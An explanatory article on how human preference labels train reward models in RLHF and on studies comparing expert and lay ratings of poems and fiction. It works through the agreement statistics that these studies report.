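# Expert and lay disagreement in human preference labels for specialist outputs

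## How do people's choices become the labels that train a reward model?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to predict text and then to write text that people prefer. A common method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters choose the better of two outputs, and each recorded choice is a preference label. The developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any output, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score well.

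Software can often check a sum or a piece of code, but it can't check a poem in a comparable way, and it catches only some of what matters in a translation or a legal opinion. Poems, translations and legal opinions are specialist outputs, meaning that they come from fields with trained practitioners, who may notice things most readers miss. A poet and a casual reader may pick different poems from the same pair, in which case the label depends on which of them the developer asked. How often this happens, and whose choice should count when it does, are questions for the psychology of art, the sociology of expertise and the philosophy of taste as much as for machine learning.

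### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two poems written in response to the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other from ChatGPT, in February 2025. The first poem is in rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The second rhymes only occasionally, and its joke is based on the popular belief that goldfish have a three-second memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new.

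Suppose a rater picks the first of two poems. The interface may also ask how strongly they prefer it. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, though some others do. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually reduce the answer to two fields, "chosen" and "rejected", before training. The training example is then a prompt, a chosen poem and a rejected poem. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that poem to the other one shown, so both could be bad.

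Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used people's choices to train a reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To get more comparisons from each sitting, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine outputs for a prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model was a language model with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that produces a single number.

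To connect those numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If poem A has score $r_A$ and poem B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, about 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and about 95% if it scores 3 points higher. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

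For each stored pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores the rhymed goldfish poem one point above the other, which gives it a probability of about 0.73. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater chose the rhymed poem, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the rater chose the other. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs. The model is a network that computes scores from the text, so a label on these two poems also shifts the scores of similar poems.

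In the last stage, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. The RLHF Book puts the length of this stage at thousands or even millions of batches. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to keep the language model from over-optimizing for the reward model's scores. They used no human labels at this stage, so if the raters had preferred couplets, the language model would be trained towards couplets without anyone reviewing the new outputs.

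The score in the formula depends on the prompt and the output, but not on the rater. Anyone who fits the formula therefore assumes that all raters share one scoring function and differ only by noise, so a rater's choice of the lower-scored poem counts as noise. A gap of 1 between two poems' scores could mean that each of 100 raters has a 73% chance of choosing the first poem, or that 73 of them would always choose the first and 27 would always choose the second.

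### Who gives the labels

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose people who did well on a screening test that measured how well candidates spotted sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They were not chosen for subject knowledge, and the researchers generally told them to skip evaluations that called for expertise they lacked.

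The workforce has since grown a great deal. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic says that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026.

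Users sometimes provide labels too, when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Lambert notes, though, that some companies use these choices only to compare models and never to train them. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that its training mix may include user data from feedback. Many teams save money by having a language model label the answers instead of a person.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best public record of how a developer recruits specialist raters. It describes an open dataset of some 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of answers in other languages needed fluency. General prompts,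 which presumably include requests for poems, had no such requirement. The guidelines also told raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset leaves out questions that doctors and lawyers would be qualified to judge.

For those, and for poetry, the evidence is mostly journalism about Mercor, a company that supplies experts to the large AI developers. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2026) reports that Mercor has more than 100,000 freelancers and includes poetry among its subjects. One freelancer, a music producer, described getting two versions of the same lyric and giving feedback on them, which is the same kind of comparison as the goldfish example, but made by a practitioner. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026), poets can earn up to $150 an hour there, after an interview conducted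 by AI. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026), a Swedish report, cites Mercor's own compilation of pay data, which lists $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. At those rates, an hour of expert time costs about as much as six to eight hours of simple labelling, so a developer needs some reason to think that the expert's label is different and worth having.

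Some of these jobs involve more than plain preference labelling. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, followed an emergency physician who tests models with cases from practice. Gold reports that Mercor's experts grade responses against a rubric they wrote after consulting others in their field. Some of the expertise therefore enters through the rubric, before anyone has looked at an answer.

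### Where the line between lay and expert falls

An expert rater has recognised training or practice in the field the output belongs to, while a lay rater has no training or practice in it. The same person can be either, depending on the output. A dermatologist is an expert rater of answers about rashes but usually a lay rater of sonnets.

"Recognised" can mean different things even within one dataset. In HelpSteer3-Preference it meant a degree for one group, a job history for another, and fluency for the multilingual group, which most native speakers have. Expertise in poetry is even harder to define. A published poet, a professor of literature who has never written a poem and a second-year student of creative writing could all count as experts, and their tastes may differ. Researchers who compare lay and expert raters define expertise differently, so two studies that both report an expert–lay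 gap may have measured different gaps. Any account of a study's result therefore has to include its criterion for expertise.

### How much raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. The trouble is that raters who toss coins also agree, half of the time if there are two options. Kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

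$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs and agree on 73. If each picks the first output half of the time, chance would produce 50 agreements, so kappa is (73 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.46. Real agreement rates are similar. Ouyang and colleagues found about 73% agreement among their contractors, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found 72% among raters of summaries. These rates are well above chance, but the raters still disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs.

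Raw percentages also mislead when the number of options changes. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, agreed with their hired raters only 46% of the time on summaries. The raters were picking the best of four, so chance agreement was 25%, compared with 50% for two options. Kappa is about 0.28, which is low but above zero.

At the other end, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They collected three to five labels per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. If even those three were too far apart, they dropped the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. Such filtering can raise kappa considerably. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had pairs of graduate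 students label 720 comparisons and got a kappa of 0.40. Removing the items with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.64 without changing any labels. This kind of filter is a sensible way to remove careless labels, but if experts and lay raters disagreed about a poem, it would remove either the minority's labels or the poem itself.

Kappa is about individual raters. Panel reliability, or alpha, is about the average score of a whole panel: how closely it would match the average of another panel of the same size and kind. If $n$ raters score a set of poems and the average correlation between any two of them is $\bar r$, then

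$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, ten raters have an alpha of 0.53 and a hundred have 0.92. (Krippendorff's alpha, which Dsouza and Kovatchev also report, is a different statistic and a relative of kappa.)

People who hardly agree with each other can still have a steady average. If 55% of a large public prefer the rhymed goldfish poem, two people drawn at random agree 50.5% of the time, barely more than chance. But a larger panel is more likely to have a majority for the rhymed poem, because individual differences cancel out and the small shared preference remains. The chance of that majority is about 59% for a panel of five, about 84% for a panel of 101, and over 99.9% for a panel of 1,001.

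This matters when comparing experts with lay raters, because expert panels are usually small. Five experts whose scores correlate at 0.4 have an alpha of 0.77, lower than the 0.92 for the hundred lay raters above, even though any two experts agree far more than any two lay raters. A high alpha means that another hundred people of the same sort would give about the same average scores, but it isn't evidence that those scores are right.

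Developers often rely on one person's choice for each comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one contractor's label each, to save money.

### Liking, quality and usefulness

A rater may choose the rhymed goldfish poem because they like it more, even if they think it is weaker. Or they may think the other poem is better but choose the rhymed one because the user probably wants something to read to a child. The same person can give different answers about the same two poems depending on whether they are judging which they like, which is better, or which would serve the user. The stored label doesn't record which of these questions the rater answered.

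Instructions push raters towards one of these, with mixed success. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the user had wanted, but conceded that a rater who sees only the prompt may guess wrong. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Wang and colleagues had raters score each of two responses for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness before ranking them. None of these scores is specifically for imagery or originality, so a poet would have to express most of their expertise through the helpfulness score.

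Dsouza and Kovatchev asked students to judge the "quality" of responses and deliberately left the term undefined. The students labelled the same material twice, once by scoring each response alone and once by choosing between two. The preference implied by a student's separate scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. In most mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other did not; few were outright reversals. The students and texts were the same in both formats, and Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that the formats may measure different things.

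Users who pick between two chatbot answers have no instructions, and they mostly don't distinguish between liking an answer and finding it useful. Lambert lists it as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values. A poet may take "Which is better?" to be about craft, while a casual reader takes it to be about enjoyment. The two would then produce different labels even if they agreed with each other when asked separately about craft and enjoyment.

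## Do lay readers and poetry experts rate poems differently?

A researcher can test whether poets and casual readers judge poems differently by giving both groups the same poems and instructions, then comparing their scores. Psychologists who study creativity had a practical reason to try this long before chatbots existed. They relied on experts to score poems and collages, but experts were expensive and hard to recruit, so the psychologists wanted to know whether students, who were easy to find, could score the work instead.

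### Scoring poems without a rubric

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the usual procedure in the early 1980s and called it the Consensual Assessment Technique. A researcher asks people to make something, such as a collage or a short poem, and recruits judges who know the field. The judges work alone, without a rubric, and don't know who made which work. They score all the works for creativity, relative to one another, on a numerical scale, and don't have to defend their scores. The researcher averages the scores for each work and calculates the panel's alpha to check that the judges weren't scoring at random.

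*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) reports that expert panels typically reach an agreement alpha above 0.70, and often one in the 0.90s. To count as a measure of creativity, the technique also depends on the assumption that the experts in a field are the final arbiters of what is creative there. If you accept that, a lay panel that disagrees with the experts is wrong by definition. A study comparing the two groups can therefore measure how much their ratings differ, but it can't determine which group to trust.

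Amabile made an early comparison of this sort using collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. Artists' scores for the collages correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' scores but at only 0.44 with psychologists'. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The psychologists were not quite lay raters, since they knew a good deal about children.

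### Ten poets, 106 students and 205 poems

In a cleaner test, Kaufman and colleagues asked 205 college students to spend about ten minutes writing a "SciFaiku", a haiku-like poem on a science fiction theme. The instructions gave examples, including "on blackhole's edge / indecision / drifts me in".

The expert raters were ten published poets, several of whom had written books, who had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. The lay raters were 106 students at a Californian university, who took part for course credit. Both groups read the poems twice, first sorting them into low, medium and high, then scoring each one for creativity from 1 to 6.

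The poets gave an average score of 3.09 and the students 4.47. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the poets had higher standards because they usually read much better poems than these. This difference hardly matters for preference labels, because a harsh judge and a generous one can rank every pair the same way.

The size of the difference is also a little suspect. The instructions asked raters to put roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which would give an average of about 3.5, so the students can't have followed them closely. The published table lists the students' highest score for a poem as 6.88, but the scale stopped at 6. The students' averages also vary more from poem to poem than a six-point scale allows, given how little the students agreed with each other. Some of these figures may be misprints, or the students' scores may be on a different scale. A different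 scale would make the comparison of averages invalid but wouldn't change the correlation between the two groups.

The correlation between the students' and poets' average scores for the poems was 0.216, so the students' averages accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the poets' averages.

The students agreed with each other more than chance would predict, but less than the poets did. Their alpha was higher (0.935, against 0.832 for the poets) only because there were so many of them. Kaufman and colleagues adjusted both figures to panels of ten and got 0.575 for the students and 0.804 for the poets. There were already ten poets, so the adjustment should have left their alpha at 0.832. The paper doesn't explain the lower figure, but the difference barely affects the comparison. Based on the unadjusted alphas, the average correlation was about 0.12 between two students and about 0.33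 between two poets.

Noise in either panel pulls a correlation towards zero, so a sceptic might blame the low figure on bored students or on the small number of poets. The standard correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

$$\frac{0.216}{\sqrt{0.832 \times 0.935}} \approx 0.245$$

This barely changes the result. If the poets and the students had applied the same standard, noise would have lowered their correlation to about 0.88, the denominator. The gap between 0.88 and the observed correlation is a real difference in what the two groups thought creative.

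If both sets of averages roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.216 means that the students' and poets' averages would put a random pair of poems in the same order about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. A developer who used the students' averages instead of the poets' to make preference labels for pairs of these poems would therefore change more than four labels in ten. The poets also often disagreed with each other. By the same calculation, any two of them would agree on about 61% of pairs.

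Kaufman and colleagues don't dismiss the students' scores as mistakes. They compare them to the MTV Movie Awards, which honour different actors from the Academy Awards because many ordinary viewers vote. A studio that wants to know how a film will sell may do better to ask those viewers. The researchers also wonder whether prize-winning poets are the right experts for ten-minute poems by students, and suggest that creative writing teachers might be better.

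These results come from one short form, one set of amateur writers and ten poets from the same workshop, who may share a taste that other poets don't. I expect the correlation to be different for sonnets, or for poems that range from dreadful to excellent.

### Beginners above *Poetry* magazine

None of the SciFaiku writers was a practised poet, so that experiment is little evidence of how lay readers respond to accomplished poetry. In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015) collected 90 short contemporary poems in three groups of 30. One group came from *Poetry*, probably the most prestigious poetry magazine in English. Another came from 15 small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The researchers took the last group from the beginners' section of an online critique forum, leaving out any poem that a moderator had praised.

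The raters were crowd workers in the United States who didn't know where the poems came from. The researchers presumed that these workers had little formal education in poetry. The raters agreed or disagreed with statements such as "This is a high quality poem", and the researchers combined the answers into scores between −4 and +4. Each poem received 20 responses for each set of statements.

| What the statements were about | *Poetry* | Small magazines | Beginners |
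|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Liking the poem | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| Willingness to spend effort on it | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| The author's skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Resemblance to other poems | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Lay readers scored the beginners highest on every measure in the table except novelty. Their scores ran opposite to the magazines' prestige, which is more striking than a low correlation. Careless raters would have produced no pattern, and the pattern remained when the researchers added test questions and bonuses to make people pay attention.

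The size of the reversal is unclear. In another questionnaire about the same poems, Lamb and colleagues measured what they called "value", using the same two statements as for quality but with different questions around them. The beginners scored 0.72 and *Poetry* 0.17, a gap less than half as large as the one for quality, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

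Lamb and colleagues suspected that the poems from *Poetry* were hard to understand, so they repeated the experiment with children's verse. They took ten poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, by writers such as Shel Silverstein, and ten by amateurs on a family poetry forum. This time the professionals' poems scored slightly higher on most criteria, but none of the differences was significant. This result fits their suspicion, but the samples were small. The researchers also hadn't screened the amateur poems for bad reviews as they had before, so the two groups may have been closer in quality.

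Lamb and colleagues used the choices of poetry magazine editors in place of expert ratings. They assumed that the editors are experts and that their choices reflect how creative a poem is, which they admit is debatable. Editors choose from what poets submit, and a well-known name or the theme of an issue may influence them. They also favor their magazine's style. According to Lamb and colleagues, the poems in *Poetry* allude heavily to other works and imply things instead of stating them, so the comparison is partly between two styles of poetry.

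Even so, a panel of published poets would be unlikely to prefer a set of poems that forum moderators had mostly sent back for basic repairs, so the direction of the reversal is probably right. But the experiment can't measure how far experts and lay readers disagree, because it has no expert scores to compare with the lay ones.

### ChatGPT against famous poets

The best-known experiments of this kind used poems by an AI system that is now several generations old. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five per poet, without picking the best.

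In the first experiment, 1,634 people each saw ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations by ChatGPT, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they were more likely to judge ChatGPT's poems to be human work than the real ones. About 90% said they read poetry a few times a year or less. Those who reported more experience with poetry did no better.

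The second experiment is closer to preference labelling. Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by humans and five by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher on overall quality, and each of them beat every human poem. Originality was the only quality on which ChatGPT's poems had no clear lead. Porter and Machery told some readers that all the poems were by people and others that all were by AI. Those told the poems were by AI gave scores about 0.8 points lower, so readers preferred the AI poems despite a prejudice against AI poetry.

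The computer scientist Ernest Davis read the whole collection and, in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), objected first to the word "indistinguishable". Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems use a regular metre, four-line stanzas and the simplest rhyme schemes, so Davis proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right about 88% of the time on both the human and the AI poems. The readers failed at a fairly easy task, probably because they had the wrong idea of what AI poems looked like. Davis expects that a few labelled examples would have corrected this.

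Davis also finds the AI poems staggeringly banal, with hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in all fifty. But Davis is only one reader and knew which poems were ChatGPT's, so this judgment can't replace blind ratings by poets. The complaint about the choice of poets is stronger, because most of the ten didn't write for a mass audience. Davis thinks readers might have liked Tennyson, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more.

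The choice of poems in the rating experiment could also have favoured ChatGPT. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the AI poems imitated the other five poets. Readers were therefore comparing Eliot's satire on a defunct Boston newspaper with a Whitman imitation about the beauty of nature. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the full collection were in Middle English, and if one of those was used, its low score is unsurprising.

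The finding that readers liked the AI poems more still stands. Davis accepts it, along with Porter and Machery's explanation that the poems were easier to understand. Davis calls it perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow poem, but insists that the real Whitman is far better. The experiments don't support newspaper claims that AI had overtaken the great poets.

A poet's fame is a weak measure of a poem's quality for the same reason a magazine's prestige is. Davis recalls an experiment, described by the critic I. A. Richards in 1929, in which students commented on thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. Some admired a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and sneered at one by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height. These were Richards's own students, so it isn't safe to assume that trained readers will prefer a famous poet's work when they don't know who wrote it.

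### Later experiments with AI poems

Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, repeated the test in Czech with a newer model, GPT-4.5. They cut 16 published poems at a natural break, gave the model the opening and asked it to write one more stanza. Each of 126 readers judged 16 stanzas, some by the model and some by the original poets, but never both versions of the same stanza. The readers guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time, close to Porter and Machery's figure.

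The readers also liked the AI stanzas more, by 2.0 to 1.4 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4. Neither score is favorable, since 2 would mean "I can't decide". With contemporary verse, they also thought the AI stanzas made more sense, by 2.49 to 1.61. The method may have contributed to this, because the readers saw each stanza alone, and a stanza from the middle of a poem can depend on what came before it.

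Only nine of the 126 readers were published poets or literary professionals. Marklová and colleagues found that a background in poetry didn't help people guess the author, but caution that they had too few experts to conclude much. They don't report whether the experts liked different stanzas than the other readers did.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, report that people tend to think a human made the works they like. In support, they reanalyze Porter and Machery's data from the 230 people who rated the ten poems without being told anything about the authors, so the study adds no new readers or poems to the evidence that lay readers prefer AI poetry.

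Chen and colleagues looked more closely at the link between liking a poem and guessing that a human wrote it. For each extra point that a reader gave a poem for quality, the chance that the reader called it human rose by 11.5 percentage points. Among participants who write poetry, the increase was 13.2 points, so the link was no weaker for them. This doesn't show which poems they liked, because a poet who disliked all five AI poems and called them all machine-made would also fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues don't report whether people who write poetry shared the general preference for the AI poems, although anyone could check this in the public data. Writing poetry is also a looser criterion for expertise than publishing it.

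Two other recent studies used readers with some training. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labelled as human 54% of the poems by established poets and 52% of the poems by an AI poet that the researchers had developed in a workshop. These readers couldn't tell the two apart either, but they gave no opinion on which poems were better.

In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five people majoring in Korean literature ranked poems in sets of three by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set contained a human poem, a default poem from GPT-5.2 and a refined one from the same model. Out of a maximum of 80 points, the human poems averaged 48.8, the refined ones 45.0 and the default ones 26.2. Unlike readers in the English and Czech experiments, these readers ranked the default AI poems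 well below the human ones. Their training may not be the reason, because the language, the model and the question also differed from those experiments, and no lay readers ranked the same poems.

Kaufman and colleagues' study is therefore the only one of these in which experts and lay readers scored the same poems for merit. Two others gave both groups the same poetry but compared their reactions. In *NeuroDante*, literature students were more mentally engaged than other students but less moved. In *Reading Russian poetry*, poets kept a steady pace, while novices sped up as they went through a poem. These results suggest that the two groups read differently, which makes it more plausible that they would also rate poems differently, but neither result measures how good the readers thought the poems were.

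### A language model as the judge

In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) gave the 90 poems that Lamb and colleagues had collected to two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. In the main experiment, a model received 15 poems, five from each group, scored them from 1 to 5 and ranked them. The researchers did this with 100 different selections, averaged each poem's position and compared the overall ranking with the order of the venues, which puts *Poetry* first, small magazines next and beginners last.

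Claude 3 Opus had the best result, a rank correlation of 0.87 for quality. Sawicki and colleagues compare this with the lay raters' best result, 0.38, but that figure is for novelty. On quality, the lay raters' correlation was −0.33, because they preferred the beginners' poems. On novelty, which the researchers call "innovativeness" in their prompts to the models, Claude's correlation was 0.70 in the experiment that produced the 0.87. Claude is well ahead on both measures, but its lead on quality is much larger than the headline comparison suggests.

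The lay raters gave their own opinions of the poems, which differed from the magazines' selection. Nobody had asked them to guess where a poem had appeared, so "outperform" is a loaded word for this comparison.

Claude may also have used information beyond the text of the poems. The poems had been online for about a decade, so they could easily have been in its training data, and Sawicki and colleagues report no test for this. The prompt also asked the model to list the poems by filename, giving the author, title and score for each. If the filenames contained the poets' names, Claude could have favoured established poets without judging the poems themselves. The Consensual Assessment Technique hides the maker's identity to prevent this.

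The scores themselves give another reason for doubt. The researchers asked in one prompt how different each poem was from other poems, and in another how similar it was. Answering both questions literally would have produced roughly opposite rankings, but Claude rated the poems from *Poetry* highest on both. It seems to have answered both questions from one general impression of each poem, based on either the writing or the name.

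A simpler experiment in the same paper makes it unlikely that poets' names explain the whole result. The models saw one poem at a time, in a prompt with a slot for the poem but none for its author, and used a description of the venues to sort it into one of the three groups. The correlation with the true order was 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Claude. A model could still have recognised a poem from its words.

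## Does the same divide appear in fiction and literary translation?

Poetry could be a special case. Few people read much of it, but many read novels, so lay readers' judgments of fiction might be closer to those of writers.

### Ten-minute stories

Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), who also ran the SciFaiku experiment, ran almost the same test on fiction in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*. They asked 205 college students to write a short story in ten minutes under one of two titles, "2305" or "Execution", and two students wrote nothing. The expert raters were ten published writers who had all read student work before, eight with a graduate degree in creative writing or English. The lay raters were 106 students who took part for course credit. Both groups scored the stories for creativity.

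The writers were only slightly harsher than the students, averaging 4.50 against 4.79. The two groups also ranked the stories far more alike than poets and students had ranked the poems. In this comparison, the first row comes from the two papers and the other rows are calculated from their figures.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the experts' and students' averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |
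| How often the two averages put a random pair in the same order | 57% | 75% |
| Average correlation between two experts | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Average correlation between two students | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Labeling pairs of these stories by the students' averages instead of the writers' would change about one label in four, compared with more than four in ten for the poems. Noise explains little of the disagreement over the stories, since correcting for it only raises the correlation between the two groups' averages from 0.71 to 0.77.

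The students agreed with each other no more about stories than about poems. In both cases, a shared preference appeared only when many students' judgments were averaged. For stories, that faint preference leaned roughly the same way as the writers'.

Small groups of students are much less reliable. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, drew 100 random panels of ten students from the same data. The panels' correlations with the writers averaged 0.56 but ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, so a researcher with only ten students could have found a gap as wide as the one for poems. In the same paper, average scores from 41 people with some relevant background, including English teachers and trainee teachers, correlated with the writers' at 0.89. A little training may be enough for judging student stories, although these raters received a small fee and may have taken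 more care than students working for course credit.

In the 2009 paper, Kaufman and colleagues suggest that lay readers did better on stories because they read more fiction than poetry. That is plausible, but students presumably know films even better, and the 2013 paper mentions a study in which critics' and students' film ratings had a correlation of only 0.43. The stories may also have varied more in basic competence than the poems. Ten minutes is enough to write three short lines, but some people will run out of time before they finish a story, and any reader can notice a missing ending.

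### Imitations of fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested more accomplished prose and collected preference labels directly. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. Each writer received 20 sample passages by a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, along with a description of the author's style and an outline of another of the author's passages. The writer then wrote a new version of that passage in the author's voice, using up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, for $75 an excerpt.

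In the "prompted" condition, three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and samples. In the second condition, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, leaving out the passage to be imitated.

The 28 writers also served as the expert raters, though never of their own work. The researchers hired 516 lay raters through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. All had college degrees and were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. The stated entry rules didn't exclude people who had studied literature, so a few may have had some training. Raters saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they saw the author's original passage as well and chose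 the excerpt closer to it in style. Three experts judged each pair, along with 19 lay raters for the prompted excerpts or 21 for the fine-tuned ones.

### Reading the odds ratios

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3, or three to one. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it is the odds that a rater picks the AI excerpt divided by the odds that the rater picks the human one. If $p$ is the probability of picking the AI excerpt, then

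$$OR = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad p = \frac{\sqrt{OR}}{1+\sqrt{OR}}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means an even split, and a higher value favours AI. The ratio squares the odds, so it makes a preference look stronger than it is. On writing quality, the experts' odds ratio for prompted AI was 0.13, or nearly eight to one in favour of the human writers. The experts actually chose the human excerpt about 2.8 times as often as the AI one, in roughly 73% of comparisons.

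The researchers give percentages for the fine-tuned condition, and these fit the formula. The percentages for the prompted condition below are calculations from it.

| | AI chosen by experts (odds ratio) | AI chosen by lay raters (odds ratio) | Kappa, experts | Kappa, lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
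| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

When the AI was only prompted, experts rated the human-written excerpts higher in quality and lay readers rated the AI excerpts higher, with a gap of about 30 percentage points between the groups. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts and the gap fell to about 12 points. The experts' new preference was modest, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%.

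The experts were the same people in both conditions, and the lay raters came from the same pool, so the size of the divide depends on which outputs they are comparing. A developer who measures the divide on one model's prose can't assume it will be the same for the next model, or for the same model after more training.

The lay raters' mild preference for prompted AI is probably real. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

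### Agreement within each group

The table uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The values imply that when judging the quality of the prompted excerpts, two experts made the same choice about 77% of the time and two lay raters about 55%. If kappa is treated as the average correlation between raters, a panel of three experts was roughly as reliable as a panel of 19 lay raters, with reliabilities of about 0.68 and 0.62.

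The experts largely agreed on the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts. Their kappa was 0.67, the highest in the study, and two experts agreed on about 84% of these pairs. The experts' 58% therefore reflects agreement that the AI excerpt was better in some pairs and the human one in others. The lay raters chose AI more often, but their kappa was 0.12, so they hardly agreed on which AI excerpts were better than the human ones.

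Pooling the labels would have hidden the experts' strong preference for the human writing. Each prompted pair had 19 lay raters for every three experts, so AI would have won about 53% of the combined quality labels, a near tie.

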